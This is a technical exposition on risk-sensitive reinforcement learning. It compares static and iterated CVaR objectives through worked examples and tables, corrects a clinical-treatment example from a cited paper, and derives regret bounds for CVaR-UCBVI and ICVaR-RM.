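In the static column, the probability of a crash once the vehicle is on the fast road rises from 0.02 to 1. This multiplies the probability of a single transition by 50, but iterated CVaR allows a factor of at most 10. In the running example, the worst distribution for iterated CVaR makes catastrophe 100 times as likely, but static CVaR allows a factor of at most 10. Each objective therefore allows distributions that the other excludes.

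Decomposing static CVaR into changing risk levels leads to the same conclusion. Static CVaR gives the fast road a probability of 0.18 instead of 0.9, a factor of 0.2, so the risk level there becomes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. At that level, only the crashes count. Iterated CVaR evaluates the same road at level 0.1, which is five times as high and therefore less cautious. In the running example's warning state, iterated CVaR is more cautious because the static level there is 1.

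According to Iancu and colleagues, one coherent risk measure is at least as cautious as another for every possible return exactly when its set of distributions contains the other's. Here neither set contains the other, so each objective is more cautious for some returns.

Iancu and colleagues also tested the claim on CVaR directly. Their counterexample uses α = 3/4 and has 16 equally likely outcomes in four groups of four. The first transition determines the group, and the second determines the outcome within it. Converted from costs to returns, with 0 for a bad outcome and 9 for a good one, their two plans compare as follows.

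| Plan | Good outcomes in each group | Chance of a bad outcome | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 75% | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 56% | 2.25 | 0 |

An agent that maximises iterated CVaR picks plan X over plan Y, although both have the same two possible returns and the bad one is less likely under Y. At α = 3/4, iterated CVaR leaves out the best outcome in each group and then the best group. This removes every good outcome from Y, but two groups in X have a second good outcome, and one of those remains. An agent that maximises static CVaR can't make this choice, because its score depends only on the probability of each return and never falls when probability moves from a bad return to a better one.

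The same authors derive tests for when the common claim holds. For two transitions, each with N equally likely next states, the tests imply that iterated CVaR is at least as cautious as static CVaR at the same α, for every possible return, only if α = 1 or α is at most 1/N. For any other α, static CVaR is more cautious for some returns. At α = 1, both objectives are the mean. When α is at most 1/N, the worst α fraction of outcomes at each transition falls entirely on the worst next state, so iterated CVaR equals the lowest return that can occur.

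### Bounds that always hold

Although iterated CVaR can be higher or lower than static CVaR at the same level, it is never lower than static CVaR at level α^(H−1). The reweighting in iterated CVaR makes no trajectory more than 1/α^(H−1) times as likely, which is the same limit that static CVaR imposes at level α^(H−1). Static CVaR at that level is therefore a minimum over a set that includes every distribution iterated CVaR allows, so it can't be higher. In the running example, where α² = 0.01, both scores are 0. In the two-road example the bound is loose, since static CVaR at level 0.01 is 0 and iterated CVaR is 7.5.

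Iancu and colleagues prove a sharper version, which also covers risk levels that differ from step to step. A chain of one-step CVaRs is no more pessimistic than static CVaR at level ε for all returns if and only if the product of the step levels is at least ε. To keep iterated CVaR from ever being more pessimistic than static CVaR at 0.1, a designer can therefore use a step level of √0.1 ≈ 0.32 for two transitions, or about 0.77 for nine. However, the resulting score can be much more lenient. In the two-road example, a step level of 0.32 gives about 8.8, compared with a static CVaR of 6.15.

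The gap between the two objectives can be larger when iterated CVaR is the more cautious one. Here, an outcome's loss is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible return. Iancu and colleagues show that the iterated CVaR of a non-negative loss is at most 1/α^(H−2) times its static CVaR. The running example reaches this limit, with a loss of 1 under static CVaR and 10 under iterated CVaR. With ten steps and α = 0.1, the limit is a factor of a hundred million, which is reached when a catastrophe requires nine one-in-ten events in a row. That catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion probability, but its iterated CVaR is the same as if it were certain.

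A cruder argument limits the gap in the other direction. The iterated CVaR of a loss is at least the mean loss, and the static CVaR is at most 1/α times the mean loss. At α = 0.1, the iterated CVaR is therefore at least a tenth of the static CVaR, however long the episode. So iterated CVaR can exaggerate a remote risk enormously, but it can understate a risk relative to static CVaR by at most a factor of 1/α.

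Some measures that treat the two transitions differently do have a reliable order. Iancu and colleagues compare static CVaR with measures that use CVaR at one transition and either the mean or the worst case at the other. At α = 0.1, the two examples give these values.

| Score at the first transition, then at the second | Running example | Two-road example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, then CVaR | 9 | 7.95 |
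| CVaR, then mean | 9 | 7.5 |
| Static CVaR of the return | 9 | 6.15 |
| CVaR, then worst case | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case, then CVaR | 0 | 7.5 |
| CVaR, then CVaR | 0 | 7.5 |

Using CVaR at one step and the mean at the other, in either order, never gives a lower score than static CVaR. If the mean is used at the second step, each branch's bad endings are averaged with its good ones, which can't lower the score. If the mean is used at the first step, the calculation averages the worst tenth of every branch. Together these make up a tenth of all episodes, and static CVaR averages the worst tenth overall, so its score can't be higher.

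Using CVaR at the first stage and the worst case at the second never gives a higher score than static CVaR, because it replaces every return with the lowest return in its branch. The reverse order has no such guarantee, because taking the worst case first can select the slow road and leave out the crashes, as iterated CVaR does (last column). Extra pessimism therefore guarantees a score no higher than that of static CVaR only if it applies to the final stage.

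Iancu and colleagues identify the least pessimistic coherent risk measure that is time consistent and never less cautious than static CVaR. This measure uses the worst case in any branch that the agent enters with probability 1 − α or less. In a branch with a higher probability p, it uses CVaR at level (p − 1 + α)/p. For example, at α = 0.1, it uses a level of about 0.05 in a branch with probability 0.95, and the worst case in any branch with probability 0.9 or less.

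The rule is this severe because static CVaR can count only the worst ending in a branch that isn't too likely. To match that in every problem, a time-consistent measure has to use the worst outcome almost everywhere after the first transition. In the two-road example, such a measure gives 0. Iterated CVaR's constant step level is far milder, so it can't provide the same guarantee.

*Bounds for nested law invariant coherent risk measures* (Xin and Shapiro, 2012) also derives lower and upper bounds for nested measures, including nested CVaR.

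For other risk measures, it can be difficult even to tell whether one dominates another. Iancu and colleagues study distortion risk measures, a family that includes CVaR and uses a fixed function of probability to give bad outcomes extra weight. Testing dominance in this family is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. Their proof shows that a method for measuring the gap between two such measures could also solve a standard hard problem, deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given total.

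For CVaR, only one direction of the comparison is easier to check. Multiplying the step levels is enough to determine whether a chain of CVaRs is never more pessimistic than static CVaR. To determine whether the chain is never less pessimistic, the algorithm that Iancu and colleagues describe needs time of order N^(T²), where T is the number of transitions and each transition has N equally likely next states. With two next states and ten transitions, N^(T²) is 2^100.

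Nesting does add caution for at least one other risk measure. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) studies the entropic risk measure with discounted rewards, where the nested score is always more pessimistic than the static one for a risk-averse agent. Discounting makes later rewards smaller, so the static score behaves as if risk aversion declined at each step, while the nested score keeps it at its initial strength. With CVaR, the static score's risk level rises in some branches and falls in others, so the nested score, which holds the level constant, can be more or less cautious than the static one.

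### The clinical example recomputed

The main worked example behind the common claim is a choice between two treatments, in an appendix to the paper by Du and colleagues. They score outcomes by cost, so lower is better, and set α = 0.05. After the choice, there are two random transitions, each of which goes badly with probability 0.05 under the first treatment and 0.01 under the second. The patient dies if both go badly, improves if one does, and recovers fully if neither does. Multiplying the probabilities gives the following outcome probabilities.

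| Outcome | Cost | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Getting better | 0.5 | 0 | 1.98% |
| Much better | 0.4 | 9.5% | 0 |
| Fully cured | 0 | 90.25% | 98.01% |

For the first treatment, the worst 5% of outcomes are the deaths (0.25% of all patients) and another 4.75% of all patients, each with cost 0.4. Static CVaR is therefore (0.0025 × 1 + 0.0475 × 0.4)/0.05 = 0.43, which matches the paper's value.

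For the second treatment, the May 2023 version of the paper gives 0.501, and concludes that static CVaR favours the first treatment despite its higher death rate. That figure assigns a cost of 0.5 to all of the worst 5% except the deaths. But only 1.98% of patients have that cost. The remaining 3.01% needed to fill the worst 5% are fully cured and cost nothing. The correct value is

(0.0001 × 1 + 0.0198 × 0.5 + 0.0301 × 0)/0.05 = 0.2.

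Static CVaR therefore favours the second treatment, with a value of 0.2 against 0.43 for the first. The paper's iterated values, 1 for the first treatment and 0.2 for the second, are correct, so both objectives choose the second treatment, which has the lower risk of death. The paper also describes static CVaR as favouring better average results, but here the treatment that both objectives choose also has the lower mean cost, 0.01 against 0.0405.

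The example works if the risk level is changed to α = 0.02. Static CVaR is then 0.475 for the first treatment and 0.5 for the second, while iterated CVaR is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The static-CVaR agent now picks the first treatment, which has 25 times the death rate, and the iterated-CVaR agent picks the second. The agents disagree for α between about 0.0145 and 0.0213. Outside that range, static CVaR also favours the second treatment.

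The example shows, as Du and colleagues intended, that static CVaR sometimes accepts a risk of death that iterated CVaR rejects, but it can't show that this is the general pattern. They don't compare the two objectives in their experiments either. They test ICVaR-RM against a risk-neutral algorithm and one that uses exponential utility, and judge all three by regret under iterated CVaR.

### The same risk in different time steps

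Merging the running example's two random transitions into one raises its iterated CVaR from 0 to 9, although the distribution of returns stays the same. Because of this dependence on timing, an agent's choices can contradict the common claim even when every episode returns either 0 or 10. Suppose one plan has a 5% chance of catastrophe on its first transition and no risk afterwards. Its iterated CVaR is (0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 10)/0.1 = 5. The running example's risky route has only a 1% chance of catastrophe, but its iterated CVaR is 0. An iterated-CVaR agent therefore prefers the plan that is five times as likely to end in catastrophe. When these are the only two returns, static CVaR is 10 × (1 − p/α) for any catastrophe probability p up to α. It is therefore higher for the less dangerous plan in that range, but it is 0 for every plan with p above α.

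Dividing a risk into more steps doesn't always lower the iterated score. A catastrophe can also strike without warning, with a small chance at every step, instead of building up through a series of bad events. Let each of n transitions lead to catastrophe with probability h, and let the return be 10 if the agent survives them all. At each step CVaR multiplies the value of surviving by 1 − h/α, so iterated CVaR is

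10 × (1 − h/α)^n.

For a total risk of 1%, the three patterns compare as follows at α = 0.1.

| How the 1% risk arises | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| On a single transition | 9 | 9 |
| Through two one-in-ten events in a row | 9 | 0 |
| With an equal chance on each of 20 transitions | 9 | 9.04 |

Spreading a sudden risk over 20 steps makes the iterated score slightly higher than the static one. Iterated CVaR's pessimistic distribution makes catastrophe ten times as likely at each step, but catastrophe can happen only once, so its total probability rises by slightly less than a factor of ten. Static CVaR raises the total probability by the full factor of ten.

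The difference becomes large at higher risks. A drone flight with 20 transitions, each with a 0.5% chance of a crash, has a total crash probability of about 9.5%. Its static CVaR is 0.46 and its iterated CVaR is 3.58. If staying on the ground gives a guaranteed return of 2, the static-CVaR agent stays there and the iterated-CVaR agent flies.

In the helicopter example that Du and colleagues describe, by contrast, a sensor or control failure may occur at each step, and the policy should keep it from causing a crash. The agent can still act after the failure, as it can after the warning state. Unlike static CVaR, iterated CVaR applies the full risk level to whatever can happen after the failure, so the rarity of failures gives the agent no reason to gamble once one occurs. The case for iterated CVaR is therefore strongest when there is a warning and time to respond. When a crash comes without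 warning, applying CVaR at every step can make the agent less careful.

Extra steps have no effect if nothing random happens in them, because the CVaR of a constant is that constant. The effect of iteration depends on how many separate random transitions lie between the agent and the outcome. An engineer who models a robot's movements in tenths of a second instead of seconds may change that number, and therefore the best policy, without changing the robot or α. The meaning of α in iterated CVaR therefore depends on the choice of time steps.

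Replacing CVaR with another coherent, law-invariant measure at each step would not remove this dependence, unless the new measure is the mean or the worst case. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2012) finds these two exceptions for compositions of such measures on finite scenario trees, and they are the same two that Kupper and Schachermayer find.

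## How much regret does CVaR of the total return cost?

On the hardest problems, a learner that maximises static CVaR at α = 0.1 needs about ten times as many episodes as one that maximises the mean to get equally close to its best policy. For large K, the best regret any algorithm can guarantee grows like √(SAK/α), apart from logarithmic factors. At α = 1 this is √(SAK), the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. Lowering α to 0.1 multiplies the regret by √10, or about 3.2. Average regret per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so offsetting this increase takes ten times as many episodes.

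Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that no algorithm can beat this rate. In August 2026, Chen proved that Wang and colleagues' algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, achieves it for every distribution of returns if the learner knows the reward distributions and K is large enough.

Both papers scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so this section divides the returns in the running example by 10. Du and colleagues and Bastani and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so in their units every regret is H times as large and √(SAK/α) becomes H√(SAK/α). Static and iterated CVaR coincide at α = 1, so the bounds can be compared directly there. The bound for ICVaR-RM is then HS√(HAK), which is √(HS) times the converted rate of H√(SAK).

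### Two actions that are hard to tell apart

The lower bound starts with a bandit, a problem with one decision per episode. Suppose two actions each return either 0 or 1. The first returns 0 with probability α, so the worst α fraction of its outcomes are all 0 and its CVaR is 0. The second returns 0 with probability α − ε, so the remaining ε of its worst α fraction consists of 1s and its CVaR is ε/α. For example, if α = 0.1 and the actions return 0 with probabilities 10% and 9%, their CVaRs are 0 and 0.1, although their means differ by only 0.01.

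CVaR magnifies the difference between the actions by 1/α, but it doesn't make the difference easier to detect. The learner still has to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 9%. It has to try an action about 900 times before the standard error of the estimated failure rate falls to 0.01, and every episode in which it takes the worse action adds 0.1 to the regret.

If ε is large, the learner soon finds the better action. If ε is tiny, a mistake costs little. The worst case lies in between, and Wang and colleagues find it by comparing two problems. In the first, one action has failure probability α − ε and all the others have α. The second problem is the same, except that the action the learner tries least often, among those others, now has failure probability α − 2ε and is the best. The learner tries that action at most K/(A − 1) times on average, so it has little data with which to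 tell the problems apart. The evidence, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of data, is at most

8ε²K / ((A − 1)α).

Setting ε² = (A − 1)α/(8K) makes this equal to 1, which is too little for a reliable decision. Whatever the learner does, in at least one of the two problems it has a substantial chance of losing ε/α in at least half of its episodes, so its regret there is of order Kε/α, or √(AK/α). The argument requires K to be at least of order A/α, because otherwise ε would be too large for the failure probabilities to make sense.

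The lower bound contains 1/√α instead of 1/α because rare failures produce less noisy data. The result of a single try has a standard deviation of about √α, which reduces the 1/α magnification to about 1/√α. An upper bound can match the lower one only if its proof uses this low noise.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to several steps by arranging the states in a tree. Each action leads to a different branch, and the only reward comes after the last action, so every sequence of H actions works like one action in a bandit. With two actions and three steps, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 states and eight sequences. In general there are Aᴴ = (A − 1)S + 1 sequences, so the lower bound becomes √(SAK/α).

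In this tree the learner doesn't know the probability of a reward at the end, whereas CVaR-UCBVI assumes known reward distributions. This difference doesn't change the form of the lower bound. Each final action could instead lead at random to one of two extra states with known rewards of 0 and 1, which would put the same uncertainty in the transitions.

### How CVaR-UCBVI chooses a policy

CVaR-UCBVI extends UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Azar, Osband and Munos introduced in 2017 to maximise the mean. CVaR-UCBVI estimates the smallest expected shortfall, Wₕ(s,b), for each state and budget. It takes five steps in each episode.

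1. It estimates the transition probabilities from its counts. If action a in state s has led to s′ in 30 of 100 tries, the estimate is 0.3. The counts combine all steps of the episode, because the true probabilities don't depend on the step.

2. It works backwards from the end, where the shortfall is b⁺. For each state, budget and action, it averages the next step's estimates and subtracts an exploration bonus:

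 Ûₕ(s,b,a) = Σ p̂(s′|s,a) Ŵₕ₊₁(s′, b − r(s,a)) − bonus, summed over s′.

 It selects the action with the lowest result. That result becomes Ŵₕ(s,b), or 0 if it is negative.

3. It picks the starting budget b̂ between 0 and 1 that maximises b − Ŵ₁(s₁,b)/α.

4. It plays the episode with the selected actions, updating the budget as it goes.

5. It adds the observed transitions to its counts.

With high probability, the resulting shortfall estimates lie below the true values, so the CVaR estimates are optimistic.

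The simpler of the algorithm's two bonuses comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded observations can be from its mean. The bonus is √(L/n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state, L = ln(HSAK/δ), and δ is the chance of failure that the guarantee allows. The bonus doesn't depend on the budget, because the learner already knows exactly how each reward changes the budget.

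In the exit example, with a budget of 1, continuing from the warning state has an expected shortfall of 0.1 and exiting has one of 0.5. Suppose that the averages in the warning state match these values, that the estimates for all other states are exact, and that L is 15.8 (which corresponds to six states, two actions, three steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05). The learner exits whenever

0.5 − √(15.8/number of exits) < 0.1 − √(15.8/number of continuations).

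Over 10,000 episodes, it reaches the warning state about 1,000 times, exits on about 56 of those visits, and continues on the rest. The exits become less frequent over time because each one shrinks the bonus that made exiting look attractive.

### Why rarely visited states add little regret

A learner gathers data slowly in a state it seldom reaches, but for static CVaR, a mistake in a rare state also has little effect on the score. The table varies the probability of the warning state in the exit example and keeps everything else the same, including α = 0.1.

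| Probability of the warning state | Episodes needed per visit | Regret per episode if the plan is to exit | Regret for each exit observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 4 |

When the warning state becomes ten times rarer, the learner needs ten times as many episodes to learn about it, but each episode adds a tenth as much regret, so the total stays the same. The 56 exits add about 224 to the total regret whether the learner reaches the state in one episode out of ten or one out of a thousand, although in the second case the learner takes about a million episodes to make them.

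The last column stays constant because static CVaR multiplies the probability of a trajectory by at most 1/α. A state that the learner reaches with probability w therefore has weight at most w/α in the score. Exiting there adds 0.4 to the shortfall, which lowers the score by at most 0.4w/α. The learner observes one exit every 1/w episodes, and multiplying the two cancels w and leaves 0.4/α = 4.

The general proof follows the same logic. Let Y = (b̂ − R)⁺ be the shortfall of the policy that the learner plays, where R is its return. Define the estimation error as

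Δ = E[Y] − Ŵ₁(s₁,b̂).

Because the learner is optimistic, its regret in the episode is at most the inflated score, b̂ − Ŵ₁(s₁,b̂)/α, minus the policy's true CVaR. That CVaR is at least b̂ − E[Y]/α, so the regret is at most Δ/α.

Wang and colleagues then bound Δ by a constant times the total bonus that the policy expects to meet along its own episodes, plus a smaller correction. The expectation uses the true transition probabilities, so a bonus in a rare state counts only as often as the learner goes there, and each visit with that action reduces it. For one state and action, the Hoeffding bonuses over the first n tries add up to about 2√(nL). The learner makes HK tries in all, and the total is largest when it spreads them evenly over the SA pairs of states and actions. The bonuses then add up to order √(SAHK), and dividing by α gives a regret of order

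√(SAHK)/α.

This bound contains no minimum visitation probability. With iterated CVaR, the reweighting can exceed 1/α, and Du and colleagues point out that a state's contribution to regret is then not proportional to how often the learner visits it.

### Measuring the noise more carefully

The Hoeffding bound is √(H/α) times the lower bound. It is too high because, at every step of the episode, the bonus allows for the most noise a number between 0 and 1 can have.

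The second bonus comes from Bernstein's inequality. Its main term is √(2VL/n), where V is the variance of the next step's estimated shortfall. In the warning state with a budget of 1, V is 0.09 for continuing. Exiting always leaves the same shortfall, so V and the main term are both 0. The bonus also includes L/n and a term that allows for errors in the estimated shortfalls used to calculate V. This last term requires a second set of estimates that lie above the true values. Unlike the Hoeffding bonus, the Bernstein bonus depends on the budget.

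The benefit comes from the law of total variance. When the one-step variances are added up over an episode, their expected total equals the variance of the final shortfall Y. That variance is at most 1, however many steps the episode has. For large K, the regret is therefore at most of order

(1/α) × √(SA × total variance),

where the total variance is the sum of Var(Y) over all K episodes. If each variance is at most 1, the total is at most K and the regret is of order √(SAK)/α. The factor √H has gone. If each variance is only about α, the total is about αK and the regret falls to √(SAK/α), which matches the lower bound.

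In 2023, Wang and colleagues needed an extra assumption to prove the smaller variance. They assumed that, for every policy and starting budget, the return has a continuous distribution whose density never falls below some positive minimum. The learner's budget b̂ is then close to the true α-quantile of the return, and the return falls below that quantile with probability α. The shortfall is 0 in all other episodes, so its variance is also about α.

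The assumption fails whenever the return can take only finitely many values, as in every example here. It also fails for the tree used to prove the lower bound, so the matching upper bound didn't cover the problems known to be hard.

Without the assumption, the learner may be unable to find the quantile. Wang and colleagues give the example of a fair coin that returns 0 or 1. Its median, by the usual definition, is 0, but half the time the median of an odd number of tosses is 1, however many tosses there are. For bandits, they avoided this problem by comparing the CVaR of the observed returns directly with the true CVaR, which gave a bound of order √(AK/α) for any distribution of returns between 0 and 1. They left open whether a similar approach would work over several steps.

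### Chen's argument

Chen's proof leaves the algorithm unchanged and never looks for the quantile. It compares the learner's chosen budget with a budget of 0.

- Returns are never negative, so a budget of 0 leaves no shortfall. The estimate Ŵ₁(s₁,0) is also 0, because it can be neither negative nor above the true value. A budget of 0 therefore scores 0 − 0/α = 0.
- The learner picks the budget with the highest score, so b̂ − Ŵ₁(s₁,b̂)/α is at least 0. It follows that Ŵ₁(s₁,b̂) ≤ αb̂ ≤ α.
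- The true mean shortfall is the estimate plus the estimation error, so E[Y] ≤ α + Δ.
- Y lies between 0 and 1, so Y² ≤ Y. Therefore Var(Y) ≤ E[Y²] ≤ E[Y] ≤ α + Δ.

Over K episodes, the total variance is at most αK plus the sum of the estimation errors. That sum grows like √K, so for large K it is small compared with αK. Substituting αK for the total variance gives √(SAK/α).

The running example shows why the mean shortfall works where the quantile doesn't. In the general case, Wang and colleagues bound the shortfall's variance by the probability that the return is at most the budget. With a budget of 1, that probability is 1 in this example. But 99% of episodes return exactly 1 and have no shortfall. The shortfall has a mean of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0099, well below α = 0.1. A large group of episodes that exactly meet the budget complicates the search for the quantile but adds nothing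 to the mean shortfall.

The table lists the upper bounds by date, for returns between 0 and 1, and omits constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. The last column uses S = 20, H = 10 and α = 0.1.

| Date | Result | Condition on returns | Regret | Multiple of the lower bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bastani and colleagues | Maximum return has positive probability | √(S³AHK)/α | S√(H/α) | 200 |
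| May 2023 | Wang and colleagues, Hoeffding bonus | None | √(SAHK)/α | √(H/α) | 10 |
| May 2023 | Wang and colleagues, Bernstein bonus | None | √(SAK)/α | 1/√α | 3.2 |
| May 2023 | Wang and colleagues, Bernstein bonus | Density above a positive minimum | √(SAK/α) | 1 | 1 |
| August 2026 | Chen, Bernstein bonus | None | √(SAK/α) | 1 | 1 |

The bound of Bastani and colleagues, in its original units, is H times the table entry. Their learner also has to estimate the reward distributions, which the later papers take as known, so the first row is for a somewhat harder problem. Bastani and colleagues attributed one factor of √S to this estimation and another to how they shift transition probability towards the imaginary best state. They expected that more careful work could remove both factors.

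### How many episodes the result needs

Chen's full bound has two further terms. With probability at least 1 − δ, if L is at least 1, the regret is at most

25L√(SAK/α) + 300L²SAHK^(1/4)/α + 400L³S²AH/α.

The second and third terms grow more slowly with K than the first, but they still contain 1/α. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Chen finds that the first term is the largest when

K ≥ S²A²H⁴/α² and K ≥ S³AH²/α.

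For the exit example, with six states, two actions and three steps, the first condition requires about 1.2 million episodes and the second about 39,000. With 20 states, five actions and ten steps, the first condition requires ten billion episodes. Halving α quadruples that number. If a designer lowers α as K grows, the first term may never dominate, and Chen doesn't claim the algorithm is optimal in that case.

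The constants raise these numbers much further. No algorithm can have a regret above K when returns lie between 0 and 1, so a bound is informative only once it falls below K. For the problem with 20 states, at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Chen's bound falls below K after about 15 trillion episodes. The constants come from convenient steps in the proof, and the algorithm may do far better in practice. The result establishes how regret grows with S, A, K and 1/α in the long run, but we can't use it to predict how many episodes a particular system will need.

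The budget can be any number between 0 and 1, so a computer can't calculate a separate estimate for every value. Wang and colleagues round each reward up to a multiple of a small number η, which keeps the budget on a grid. The algorithm then takes computing time of order S²AHK/η², and the rounding adds at most KHη/α to the regret.

With the suggested η = 1/√K, the extra regret is up to H√K/α, which grows with K as fast as the main term. In the problem with 20 states, it is about three times the main term, ignoring constants and logarithms. Setting η = 1/K limits the extra regret to H/α, but the computing time then grows like K³. When all rewards already lie on a coarse grid, as in the exit example, the learner needs no rounding and avoids both the extra regret and the extra computing time.

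All of these bounds also grow with the number of states, so they are of little use for problems with very many states. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the number of states with the dimension d of a hidden structure in the transition probabilities. Its algorithm finds a policy whose static CVaR is within ε of the best after on the order of H⁷A²d⁴/(α²ε²) episodes.

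*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, September 2026) extends regret bounds for static CVaR to a learner that sees human comparisons of trajectories instead of rewards. It shows that when the transition probabilities are known and an adversary flips up to C of the comparisons, the main part of the regret grows like √(K/α) plus a penalty proportional to C/α.

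## Why does iterated CVaR regret depend on the hardest state to reach?

Under static CVaR, a state's weight in the score is at most 1/α times the probability of reaching it, so a learner loses little while it gathers data about rare states. Iterated CVaR has no such limit, so a state that the learner reaches once in a thousand episodes can determine the whole score. Until the learner has enough data from that state, it may play a bad policy in every episode. Du and colleagues' regret bound therefore contains the minimum visitation probability, w_min, which is the smallest non-zero probability with which any policy reaches any state at any step.

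### A rare state can decide the score

Suppose the exit example, with returns again divided by 10, has several warnings in a row instead of one. Each warning follows the previous one with probability 0.1. If any warning fails to appear, the episode is safe and returns 1. After the last warning, the agent chooses as before between continuing and exiting. Continuing ends in catastrophe with probability 0.1, and exiting gives a certain return of 0.5.

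At α = 0.1, each warning makes up the whole worst tenth of the next states, so the recursion passes the value of the last warning state back to the start unchanged. Iterated CVaR is 0 if the agent plans to continue and 0.5 if it plans to exit, no matter how many warnings come first.

| Warnings before the choice | Probability of reaching the choice | Episodes needed per visit | Regret per episode if the plan is to continue | Regret for each visit |
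|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |

Under static CVaR, the learner gets less data about a state that is harder to reach, but a mistake there also adds proportionally less regret. Under iterated CVaR, the data still become scarcer, but the regret from a mistake doesn't shrink. If the learner needs to try an action 50 times to judge it, and can try it only after three warnings in a row, this takes about 50,000 episodes. A learner that plans to continue throughout accumulates a regret of about 25,000. It can't speed this up, because the warnings appear by chance.

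A rare state matters this much when it lies behind several unlikely transitions, because iterated CVaR gives more weight to bad outcomes at each one. If a single transition led to the choice with probability 0.001, CVaR could raise that probability only to 0.01, and planning to continue would add 0.005 to the regret per episode instead of 0.5.

### ICVaR-RM line by line

Written out, the optimistic recursion that ICVaR-RM runs before each episode is

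Q̄ₕ(s,a) = min{ r(s,a) + CVaR of V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) + (H/α)√(L/n), H }, with s′ drawn from p̂(·|s,a),

V̄ₕ(s) = max over a of Q̄ₕ(s,a).

The bars mark optimistic estimates, p̂ is the observed frequency of each next state, and n is the number of times the learner has tried action a in state s. The logarithmic factor is L = ln(5KHSA/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure.

To compute the CVaR term, the algorithm sorts the next states by their estimated values and averages over the worst α share of the observed transitions. Suppose α = 0.1, the warning state has an estimated value of 0.5 and the safe state has 1. If 12 of 100 tries led to the warning state, the worst tenth all led there and the term is 0.5. If 8 did, the term is (0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1)/0.1 = 0.6. Sorting S states takes time of order S log S, so this step takes little longer than computing an ordinary average.

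The bonus comes from Brown's inequality, which limits how far the CVaR of n observations can be from the true CVaR. The learner then plays the actions with the highest Q̄.

The bonus alone exceeds H until n passes L/α², so until then every action's estimate stays at the cap, whatever the learner has observed. In the original exit example, with 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, L is about 17.4 and L/α² is about 1,740. The warning state appears only about 1,000 times in those episodes, so the estimates for continuing and exiting are both still at the cap at the end, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

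### The bound and its two factors

With probability at least 1 − δ, and for large enough K, the regret of ICVaR-RM is at most of order

min{ 1/√w_min, 1/√(α^(H−1)) } × HS√(KHA)/α,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The last part would be there even if every state were easy to reach. The minimum in front is the price of rare states, and it has two limits because two separate arguments apply. The table takes α = 0.1 and w_min = 0.001.

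| Horizon H | 1/√w_min | 1/√(α^(H−1)) | Factor in the bound | Multiple of episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 32 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 100 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 31,623 | 32 | 1,000 |

For three steps, the factor is 10 and comes from α. For five steps, α alone would give 100, but w_min limits the factor to about 32. The last column is the square of the factor because the average regret shrinks like 1/√K. The column's maximum of 1,000 is 1/w_min, the average number of episodes the learner needs to visit the rarest state once.

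Du and colleagues also give an algorithm that searches for a good policy without counting the regret along the way. With high probability, ICVaR-BPI returns a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes of order

min{ 1/w_min, 1/α^(H−1) } × H³S²A/(α²ε²),

again apart from logarithms. The regret bound implies the same number, if we ask when the average regret falls to ε. Dropping the requirement to behave well during learning therefore doesn't remove the cost of rare states from their guarantees.

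The table keeps w_min fixed as the horizon grows, which is often unrealistic. In a chain of one-in-ten warnings, w_min shrinks by a factor of ten with every added step. At α = 0.1 it equals α^(H−1), so both limits grow exponentially and the one based on w_min is no lower than the other. The w_min limit helps in long episodes where every state stays reasonably easy to reach.

In other problems, w_min makes the bound looser than necessary, because the minimum is taken over all states, including those that don't affect the score. Suppose the safe branch of a long episode contains a one-in-a-million windfall. Then w_min is below one in a million, although the windfall never falls in the worst tenth and the learner gains nothing by studying it.

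The constants are also large. In the exit example, the rarest state is the catastrophe, with w_min = 0.01, and α² is also 0.01, so the factor is 10. With the constant of 10 from the proof, it takes about 260 billion episodes for the main term to fall below KH, the largest regret possible with these reward limits.

### From one step's error to the whole regret

As with static CVaR, optimism ensures that the regret in an episode is at most V̄₁ − V₁ at the initial state, where V̄₁ is the optimistic value estimate and V₁ is the true value of the policy the learner plays.

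At each step, three things contribute to this gap. The first is the bonus. The second is the error from using p̂ instead of p, which is at most (4H/α)√(SL/n). The extra √S arises because V̄ depends on the same data as p̂, so the error limit has to hold for every possible value function at once. Together these two are at most

(5H/α)√(SL/n).

The third is the gap that already exists at the next step, where V̄ₕ₊₁ exceeds Vₕ₊₁. For an ordinary mean, the effect of this gap would be its average over the next states. CVaR isn't linear, so the proof needs a substitute. Let β(s′) be the probability of each next state when the transition always falls in the worst α share according to V. Then

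CVaR(V̄) − CVaR(V) ≤ Σ β(s′) × [V̄(s′) − V(s′)], summed over s′.

Du and colleagues prove this inequality by tracking how states change places in the sorted order, but the dual form of CVaR gives a shorter proof. CVaR(V̄) is the lowest mean of V̄ under any allowed reweighting, and β is one allowed reweighting, so CVaR(V̄) is at most the mean of V̄ under β. CVaR(V) equals the mean of V under β. Therefore, CVaR(V̄) − CVaR(V) is at most the mean of V̄ − V under β.

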